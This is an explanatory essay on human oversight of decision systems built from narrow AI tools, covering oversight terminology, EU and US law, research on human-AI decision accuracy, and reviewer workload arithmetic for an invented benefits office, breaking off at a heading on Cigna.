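# Human oversight of decision systems built from many narrow AI tools

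## What these systems are and what people do in them

In many hospitals, benefit offices, insurers and military staffs, several AI tools each supply a piece of analysis on a case, and a person, called the reviewer, examines their outputs and makes the final decision. Each is a narrow tool, meaning an AI system that does one bounded analytic task, such as scoring, detecting, matching or summarising, and takes no action itself. The Mayo Clinic, which has 17 radiology algorithms, is one example.

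*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a single tool used in breast screening, which scans mammograms and flags likely abnormalities, while the radiologist looks at the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. A benefits office might have half a dozen tools doing comparable work on one application. One compares declared income with payroll records, another checks the address, and another looks for a duplicate claim. A reviewer sees all their outputs together on one screen.

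This arrangement is appealing because an organisation can test each tool on its one task, and nothing happens to the applicant or patient until a person decides. But the reviewer mostly sees what the tools have selected and computed, and usually has far less time than a person would take to decide the case without them.

### Tools that inform and agents that act

An agent, as the term is used here, is an AI system that takes actions in the world without waiting for a person, such as stopping a payment, sending a letter or booking a scan. The same software can be a tool or an agent. A program that compares an applicant's declared income with tax records and reports the gap is a tool. If it is also permitted to suspend the payment, it becomes an agent, even though its analysis is unchanged. A system's sophistication doesn't determine whether it is an agent either. Eric Drexler, for example,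 has proposed building even very advanced AI as a collection of bounded services.

In practice, a tool can come close to making a decision that formally belongs to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of HART, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's classification. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that organisations treat a system as if it operated on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

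The law may also treat a tool's output as a decision, even when a person makes the final one. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A tool without permission to act may therefore still have made much of the decision by the time a person sees the case.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

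Three phrases describe where the person stands, and people use them loosely. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces their history. "Human in the loop" comes from control engineering, and the earliest published use Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers of the time, working on problems such as missile fire control, treated the operator as a component of the circuit. Two of them, Birmingham and Taylor, argued in 1954 that the operator's job should be as simple as an amplifier's wherever practicable. "On the loop" appeared in 2000 in work on touch-feedback devices and later came to mean monitoring. "In command" entered the discussion of AI in 2019 with the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by the European Commission's expert group.

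Those guidelines list all three as ways to provide oversight. As Anderson and Fort report the definitions, a person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A person on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A person in command can oversee all of the system's activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it.

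The phrase "can intervene" is too broad, because it covers both a person who must approve each decision and a person who could stop any decision but normally lets them all run. Practical guidance tends to reserve "in the loop" for the stricter arrangement. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the phrase where a person may need to approve each decision before anyone acts on it, and datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes it in much the same way.

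Baum and Laux make the stricter reading precise by defining it in causal terms. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. This is the most useful of the definitions for someone designing a system, because they can apply it by removing the person and checking whether decisions still go out.

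In a hypothetical benefits office, six tools examine every application, a flag from any of them recommends refusal, and only a person may refuse. The reviewer is a gate for refusals, because none goes out without their approval. If the rule changes so that refusal letters go out at five o'clock unless a reviewer objects, the reviewer becomes a switch, even though the screen and the cases are the same. When three reviewers are ill, applications pile up under the original rule, while under the new one the office sends refusals that nobody has read.

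The manager who decides which tools the office uses, and who can withdraw them, is in command. Other people can be on the loop without being closely involved in individual cases. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who intervene before a decision takes effect, people who read the logs each week and correct the system's future behaviour, and people who set limits in advance and revise them based on results. The distinction doesn't depend on elapsed time, since a reviewer can still change each of a day's decisions if the office holds them in a batch and releases them only after review.

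A person who must approve each decision before it takes effect is not necessarily an overseer. Baum and Laux require an overseer to have the preparation and position to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks, which excludes someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement. They also classify oversight as an on-the-loop role by definition. The benefits reviewer therefore has two jobs, taking part in every refusal as a required step and checking the tools that recommended it. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both, but warn that reviewers who take part in the process can lose the critical distance they need to check it. The EDPS defines oversight more broadly, as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, but a required signature alone does not show that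 oversight took place under this definition either.

### Four stages of work, and ten levels of automation

Terms such as "human in the loop" describe the person's position in relation to the final decision. In a system with several tools, much of the automation happens before that decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

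In the invented office, acquiring information means fetching payroll records and extracting text from scanned letters. Analysis means comparing the records with what the applicant declared. The flag belongs to the next stage, selecting a decision, because it recommends refusal. Carrying out the decision means issuing the refusal, which the office requires a person to do. A tool that reported only the size of the difference between declared income and payroll could use the same underlying model, but it would stop at analysis and the reviewer would have to work out what follows.

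The scheme comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that control varies with the degree of automation. The scheme has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shorter list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, with less and less obligation to inform the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

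The 1978 scale mainly concerned choosing and carrying out an action. Parasuraman and colleagues extended the idea of degrees to gathering and analyzing information, so a system is rated on each of four stages instead of given a single number. Baum and Laux have a reservation about the scale because it treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, even though the system stops needing the person's approval at that step and acts unless the person vetoes it. The five o'clock rule is an example of this step.

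For a system built from narrow tools, the profile of automation across stages is more informative than any single level. An office can have people do all of the last stage and still depend heavily on automation at the start. Suppose a tool fetches the payroll record of another person with the same name. The comparison that follows is arithmetically correct but uses the wrong record, so the reviewer sees a clear discrepancy and no sign that it is spurious. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to check whose record was fetched in the first stage.

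### False flags, misses and the base rate

A flag is a tool's output marking a case as having a problem. A false flag marks a case that has no problem, and a miss is a real problem that no tool flags. How much harm each error does depends on the work. EDPS contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a screening system that fails to detect a breast cancer, which may lead to a death. In a benefits office, a false flag puts an entitled person's income at risk, and a miss means paying someone who does not qualify.

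Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tools flag, so a sensitivity of 90% means the tools miss one real problem in ten. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem, flagged or not. It depends on the caseload, so improving the tools does not change it.

Applying these terms to the invented office requires figures. The ones below are all made up, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

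| The invented benefits office | Figure |
|---|---|
| Applications received per day | 1,200 |
| Applicants not entitled (base rate) | 24 (2%) |
| Sound applications | 1,176 |
| Tools examining each application | 6 |
| Sound applications that each tool wrongly flags | 5%, independently of the other tools |
| Unsound applications that the tools together flag (sensitivity) | 90% |
| Effect of a flag | Recommends refusal |
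| Who may refuse | Only a person |
| Reviewers | 10 |
| Review time available per day, all reviewers together | 3,600 minutes |
| Time for one full review | 12 minutes |

On an average day, then, the tools flag between 21 and 22 of the 24 unsound applications and miss two or three. Here "independently" means that when one tool makes a mistake on a sound application, another tool is no more likely to make one too. That is a large assumption, because real tools that draw on the same payroll records would often be wrong about the same people.

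A single tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound applications produces about 59 false flags a day when 1,176 of the day's 1,200 applications are sound. Even if it also caught all 24 unsound applications, fewer than three in ten of its 83 flags would be right. If half of the 1,200 applications were unsound and the tool again caught them all, it would raise 600 correct flags and 30 false ones, and about 95% of its flags would be right. A reviewer who knows only the 5% rate therefore cannot tell how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on the share of applications that are sound.

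### Three questions about any such system

Anyone setting up such a system, or judging whether one is sound, needs to know who is responsible for the outcome, whether people can keep up with the system, and whether they control it.

Responsibility for a refusal easily becomes unclear when six tools, perhaps from six suppliers, contribute to it. The reviewer's name is on the letter, but someone else chose the tools, and another person decided that a flag should trigger a recommendation to refuse. The EDPS compares this to aviation, where the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, bad interfaces or pressure from the organisation, and warns against making scapegoats of supervising staff.

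Fully reviewing all 1,200 applications would take the invented office 14,400 minutes a day, four times what its reviewers have. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and the time limit was artificial, so the results don't show how fast people can review in general, but most conscientious people would probably try to check everything if nobody told them otherwise.

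Control is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because a system can have a person review every decision and still give reviewers no influence over the results. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Advisers who lack time to examine a case have little basis for overriding the algorithm, even if their manager allows it, so an office that has not worked out how much time they have for each review cannot say much about their control.

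## Deciding which decisions stay with people

An office needs to know which decisions require a person before it can tell whether it has enough reviewers. The law settles part of this, though probably less than most managers assume. The rest depends on whether a person would improve the decision and whether there is another reason to involve one.

### What the law reserves to people

In the EU, the broadest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly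 consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the outcome.

After the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a benefits office cannot safely assume that none of this concerns it just because a person signs every refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its partners, which made the actual decisions.

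The Court rejected that defence. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role.

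The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not use the GDPR to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

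A supplier of narrow tools can describe its product much as SCHUFA did, as analysis that somebody else acts on. After this ruling, that description matters very little, because the test is how strongly the customer's staff rely on the output. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even where bank staff took part in decisions, since they followed the score almost every time.

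The ruling concerned a credit agency, though, and may not fully apply to a benefits office. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the result rests on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. The case would be different for a tool whose outputs staff regularly reject. The argument about a gap also depended on the credit agency and the bank being separate organisations, whereas an office that builds its own tools can explain them itself. An office that buys six tools from six suppliers, each with its own trade secrets, looks much more like the bank.

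Such an office should at least know its agreement rate, which is the share of tool outputs that reviewers accept, right or wrong. In the invented office, most of a single tool's flags are false, so reviewers who examined them properly would reject more than they accepted. If the records show that reviewers refuse nearly everyone the tool flags, the tool is in effect making the decision, and a court could well agree. A high agreement rate is much less worrying when a tool's flags are nearly always right, so the rate means little unless the office has some idea how often they are right.

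The UK has moved to a different test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Some US states instead name a particular decision and the profession that must make it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that determination. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually. These insurance rules are easier to apply than the general ones because an insurer can tell in advance which denials they cover.

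### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR applies to decisions about people, whatever technology produces them. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, and its human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, applies mainly to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The article specifically mentions systems that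 give information or recommendations for decisions people make, so these duties can still apply to a narrow tool that takes no action itself.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, they must tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. An applicant at a benefits office would therefore be entitled to know about the tools even though a person signs the letter.

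None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028. The fields with the earlier date include employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and a benefits office would expect to fall under the last of these. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

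Neither article generally requires a person to make the decision. Providers must make oversight possible and deployers must assign people to do it, but a system could meet both requirements and still issue decisions by default. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

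Compliance will also be hard to verify. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement that oversight be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that responsibility for the duty concerning automation bias falls unevenly on providers and deployers, and that the duty is difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that reviewers attended a course on automation bias, but attendance is weak evidence that they will remember it when they are busy and reviewing a flagged case.

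### Whether a person improves the decision

Most people who ask for human review expect it to produce better decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, and draws on 74 papers selected from 5,126. Those 74 reported 106 experiments and 370 measurements of an effect. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together.

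The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into a common measure called Hedges' g. In this case it is

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how widely scores are spread, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. If scores on some test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean that people working with AI scored about 2.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone.

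Overall, combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than people working without AI (g = 0.64). The AI alone was often better than the people, so its help improved their performance, but the combination still did worse than the AI alone.

One experiment in the collection illustrates this, with opposite results on two of its three tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's prediction 69%. In classifying birds, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's prediction 90%. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either people or the AI alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone where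 the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the fact that in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

Before assigning a decision to a reviewer for the sake of accuracy, an office should therefore find out whether its reviewers or its tools do better alone on its own cases. That is harder with several narrow tools than in the experiments, because no single tool makes the whole decision. In the invented office, the closest equivalent to "AI alone" would be a rule that any flag means refusal, and under that rule false flags from just one tool would lead to about 59 entitled people being refused each day. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. Approving all 1,200 applications unread would be correct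 in 98% of cases, since only 2% of applicants are not entitled, but it would prevent no wrongful payments. The office has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment before it can judge whether reviewers or tools do better.

The results behind this average also differed greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation in their main result to real differences between the studies rather than to chance. For decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27. For tasks such as writing or making images it was 0.19, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Refusing or approving a claim is a decision task. In most of these tasks, however, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, whereas a system of narrow tools attempts to divide the work between them. Only three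 of the experiments assigned each of them separate parts of the work in advance, so the most relevant evidence is limited. Those three had a positive average effect, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is wide enough to be compatible with a considerable loss.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the AI alone probably outperforms the person alone more often now. In the experiments, adding a person did harm when that was the case. But the participants rarely had a chance to get good at working with the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session, no practice and about 30 trials. Only 10 of the studies gave any participants the correct answer after each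 case.

The average g was 0.12 where participants got this feedback and −0.17 where they did not. Neither figure is credibly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its outputs: g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. That would make sense if people can only learn which explanations to believe by finding out when the AI was wrong. But only 24 of the measurements combined explanations with feedback, and no study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

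Benefits reviewers mostly work without feedback, like the participants who received none. They may hear about a wrongful refusal if the applicant appeals, perhaps months later, and they may never learn that a claim they approved was unsound. An office that relies on its reviewers to improve decisions would have to produce feedback itself, for instance by having someone thoroughly investigate a sample of closed cases and tell reviewers what they found.

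### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if tests showed that the tools were better than the reviewers at refusing the right people, an office could have good reasons to keep a person in the decision. One is that nobody can write rules in advance for every case. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes how judges, social workers and welfare staff must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. These aims conflict, and there is no objectively correct balance between them. Suppose an applicant's payroll record shows a large payment last month, which was two years of back pay that a former employer had wrongly withheld. The income tool reports the payment correctly, but somebody has to judge whether she should lose this month's benefit because of it, and that depends on what the income rule is for.

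A person can also give the applicant a hearing. Green notes that people subject to automated decisions often get no notice of them and no real opportunity to inspect or challenge them. He also cites research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by humans, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. The right to human intervention in Article 22 addresses some of these problems, but it may apply only after the decision. The person then has to know about the right, have the means to use it and wait for the result. An applicant who is wrongly refused may have no income in the meantime, so the office should hold the hearing before it refuses an application.

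Public agencies have legitimate authority partly because their staff bring expertise to a case and can adapt policy to it. If the only reason an official can give for a refusal is that a tool flagged the application, the applicant may fairly question whether the official is needed.

These arguments don't justify involving a person in every decision. Discretion allows prejudice as well as mercy, and Green cites US studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He also accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. An applicant with a straightforward claim would probably prefer an immediate automatic approval to a sympathetic review that takes three weeks.

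These reasons call for different work, so it matters which one an office has in mind. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for a person in an automated system. The person may correct errors, take over or stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry the responsibility. They may also serve as a sign that human values played a part, slow the process down, keep a job in existence, or help users deal with the system. A reviewer who corrects errors needs the original payroll record, while one who hears applicants needs time to talk to them. An office that asks only for "a human in the loop" may end up with someone who can do neither and mainly takes the blame.

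### Green's case for overseeing the institution

Green's article is the most direct challenge to the idea that a person at the end of the process makes it safe. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two disputed sets of risk-assessment tools in the US. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of those seven defines the word precisely, but together they call for a person who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

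His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An office can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Where staff have real discretion, they often use it badly. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. US judges regularly overrode risk-assessment tools, but frequently to detain people the tools recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

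The other objection to the policies is that if everyone believes a reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can more easily adopt a poor tool and blame the reviewer afterwards. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This objection would hold even if reviewers were good at their job, because their review would still make the agency look respectable for buying a tool it should never have bought.

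The strength of the first objection depends on whether the reviewer is compared with the AI alone or with staff working without it. The meta-analysis supports Green where the AI is better alone, and he argues that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do. It also shows that people do better with AI than without it, so a reviewer with a tool may still be an improvement on staff working without one. Green himself notes that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of its errors. Berger and colleagues add that the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn. This evidence does not show that review generally works, but it suggests that Green's case is stronger against assuming that any reviewer will help than against using reviewers who are better at the work than the tools.

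Green wants agencies to justify the whole arrangement of people and algorithm before they use it, which he calls institutional oversight. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run alone. An agency would first publish a written case for the algorithm. Uses that violate people's rights would be ruled out from the start, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, relative to what is at stake. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open testing, the algorithm can make most of the decision, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps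 them.

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would use the tool, followed by monitoring once it is in service. Finally, the public, or a body accountable to it, would have to approve the plan. One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

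There are some fair objections to Green's proposal for institutional oversight. Approval happens once, for a whole class of decisions, so it cannot give an individual applicant a hearing. A council can also approve a long technical report without scrutiny as easily as a reviewer can approve a flag, and Green acknowledges that getting the public properly involved remains an open challenge. The experiments he asks for share a weakness with the ones he criticises, since staff may behave differently in a short test than after a year in the job. These are reasons not to rely on institutional oversight alone, but an office can justify its tools in advance and still have a person review each refusal. His proposal also sensibly requires an agency to decide whether to use a tool before deciding how to supervise it.

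### Assigning decisions in the benefits office

An office can work through the following questions for each decision it makes, and not once for the system as a whole.

1. Is the tool good enough for this decision, and is the use acceptable at all? If not, the office should drop or repair the tool and not add a reviewer to make up for it.
2. Does the law require a person, or would it treat the tool's output as the decision?
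3. Could someone write down in advance a rule that settles every case properly?
4. On the same cases, who does better: the reviewers, the tools, or both together?
5. What does a mistake do to the person affected, and can the office undo it in time?
6. What is the reviewer there to do, and does the reviewer have the information, authority and time to do it?

In the invented office, a tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound applications is not good enough to refuse anyone by itself, but it may be good enough to prompt a closer look. A refusal has legal effects, so in the EU it falls under Article 22 unless a person really decides. Checking for duplicate claims comes close to applying a fixed rule, while checking income and address often needs judgement. An applicant whose address doesn't match the records may have moved last week, or may be hiding a new address from a violent former partner. The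 office has no data yet on the fourth question, and would have to run a trial on applications for which it has established the right answer. The fifth question still favours having a person decide, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone without money for rent, whereas the office can try to recover a wrongful payment later.

Other decisions in the same office come out differently. The assignments below are as invented as the office's figures.

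| Decision | Who makes it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an application | A reviewer, before the letter goes out | The effect on the applicant is serious and some cases need judgement |
| Approve an application that no tool has flagged | The tools, if national law authorises it | The applicant gets what they asked for, and the office may recover a mistaken payment |
| Ask the applicant for a missing document | The tools | A mistaken request costs little, as long as no refusal follows automatically |
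| Reopen a refusal after a complaint | A second reviewer who did not make the first decision | The applicant needs a proper hearing |
| Start or stop using a tool | The manager, with public approval if Green's scheme applies | One choice affects every applicant |

The office would want a clear legal basis before letting approvals go out without a person reading them, because the wording of Article 22 isn't limited to unfavourable decisions and an approval has legal effects too. If the system refuses everyone who has not replied within 14 days, a tool that sends the request for missing documents to an old address has in practice refused the application.

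The sixth question is still unanswered for refusals. The people who review them need access to the underlying records, permission to reject a flag without justifying it to a manager each time, and enough time to read the case. The office can provide the access by changing a screen and the permission by changing a policy. The time available depends on how many applications its six tools flag in a day.

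## Working out how much review people can do

The invented office has 3,600 minutes of competent human attention available each day. This is its review capacity, and it allows 300 full reviews of 12 minutes each. False flags from just one of the office's six tools would take about 59 of those reviews.

### How false flags add up

An application goes to review if any of the six tools flags it. Each tool correctly passes 95% of sound applications, and in this office the tools make their errors independently, so the chance that all six pass a sound application is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. The other 26.5%, about 312 of the day's 1,176 sound applications, get at least one false flag. The tools also flag between 21 and 22 unsound applications, which makes about 333 flagged cases a day. Only 6.5% of these are unsound, and the rest come from people who are entitled to the benefit.

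Reviewing 333 cases takes about 4,000 minutes, but the office has only 3,600 each day, so the backlog grows by about 33 cases a day. After 20 working days it holds about 660 cases, and a newly flagged applicant waits more than two days before anyone opens the file. After a year of 250 working days, the wait is between five and six weeks.

The table shows how the load changes with the number of tools, their false-flag rate and the overlap between their errors. All the figures are invented, and every row assumes the tools together flag 90% of unsound applications.

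| Tools and their false flags | Cases flagged per day | Share of flagged cases that are unsound | Review minutes needed (3,600 available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tools, 5% each, independent | 333 | 6.5% | 4,000 |
| Ten tools, 5% each, independent | 494 | 4.4% | 5,900 |
| Six tools, 3% each, independent | 218 | 9.9% | 2,600 |
| Six tools, 5% each, half of each tool's false flags on cases that all six flag | 216 | 10% | 2,600 |
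| Six tools, 5% each, all false flags on the same cases | 80 | 27% | 960 |

Correlation between the tools' false flags reduces the number of cases to review, because several flags on one application make only one case. The daily total would be 80 if the six tools always erred on the same people, no more than a single tool would produce, and 374 if no two tools ever wrongly flagged the same person. From the six false-flag rates alone, the office can tell only that the load lies between these two figures, which is too wide a range for planning. To get a usable estimate, it has to run the tools together on a sample of its own applications and count the cases.

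Correlation also has drawbacks, since tools that raise the same false flags may also miss the same cases. It can also make the review load uneven. A faulty payroll file could lead several tools to flag hundreds of people on the same morning, even if the monthly average looks manageable.

The same arithmetic can be used to work out how much review an extra tool adds. With five independent tools, the hypothetical office would wrongly flag about 266 sound applications a day. A sixth would raise that to 312, and the extra cases would take about nine hours to review, the daily work of one and a half reviewers. Even if the sixth tool is free, a manager should ask whether the additional unsound claims it finds justify the extra review time.

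### Why waits lengthen before capacity runs out

An office whose average workload exactly matched its capacity would still develop long queues, because cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Time that reviewers spend waiting for cases is lost, while unfinished cases from busy periods carry over.

A standard formula from queueing theory covers one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. It assumes that cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. "Use" here means the share of available review time that the work takes up.

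waiting time = use ÷ (1 − use) × service time

The formula follows from two observations. A new case waits for every case ahead of it, so its average wait is the average number of cases present times the service time. By Little's law, a general result about queues, that number equals the arrival rate times the average time each case spends waiting and under review. The arrival rate times the service time is the use, so the wait equals use × (wait + service time). Solving for the wait gives the formula.

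At 80% use, the average wait is four times the service time, and at 95% it is 19 times. With 12-minute reviews, the wait rises from 48 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, so about a fifth more work makes it nearly five times as long. At 100% the formula gives no finite wait.

Pooling reviewers shortens waits considerably. If each of ten reviewers has a separate pile, each pile behaves roughly like the single queue above, and one reviewer may have nothing to do while another is hours behind. If all ten take the next case from a shared queue, no reviewer is idle while cases are waiting. The corresponding formula for ten reviewers gives an average wait of about two and a half minutes at 80% use and about 20 minutes at 95%, which is still an eightfold rise. Pooling cannot help an office whose work exceeds its capacity, such as the invented office, where use is 111%. It also requires every reviewer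 to be competent to take any case.

How much spare capacity an organisation needs depends on how much harm a delay could do. An applicant for a benefit would hardly notice a four-hour wait, but the same wait could be disastrous for a patient with a possible brain haemorrhage.

### When there is more work than time

Reviewers with C minutes available can properly examine V cases that each need L minutes only if V × L is no more than C. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that otherwise the institution leaves some cases unreviewed or reviews each less thoroughly. In the invented office, cutting each review from 12 minutes to just under 11 would stop the backlog growing. A manager would see the backlog level off but would have no figure for what reviewers had stopped checking.

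Even a seemingly small cut in review time can make reviews worse. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

A hurried patent examiner will probably find it easier to grant, but a hurried benefits reviewer could err in either direction. Accepting a flag is quick because the tool has already recommended refusal, and doing so would usually deny benefits to someone entitled to them. A reviewer who has learned that 14 flags in 15 are false may instead start dismissing them all, including the correct ones. This is alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many, especially when most are false.

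*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US practice and had a tool that marked suspected bleeding on head CT scans. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Seven said the tool had reduced their reading time, while 22, including 12 of the 23 specialists in brain imaging, said the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits.

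Only two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their own first impression. If they act on that distrust, most alerts that could have corrected a radiologist failed to do so. But a radiologist can distrust an alert and still look at the scan again, and 23 agreed that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. The survey covered opinions about one product, not what the radiologists did, but it shows that a tool can seem unreliable to its users even after a regulator has cleared it for sale. Del Gaizo and colleagues connect this impression to the low base rate, which is also why most of the invented office's flags are false.

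### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

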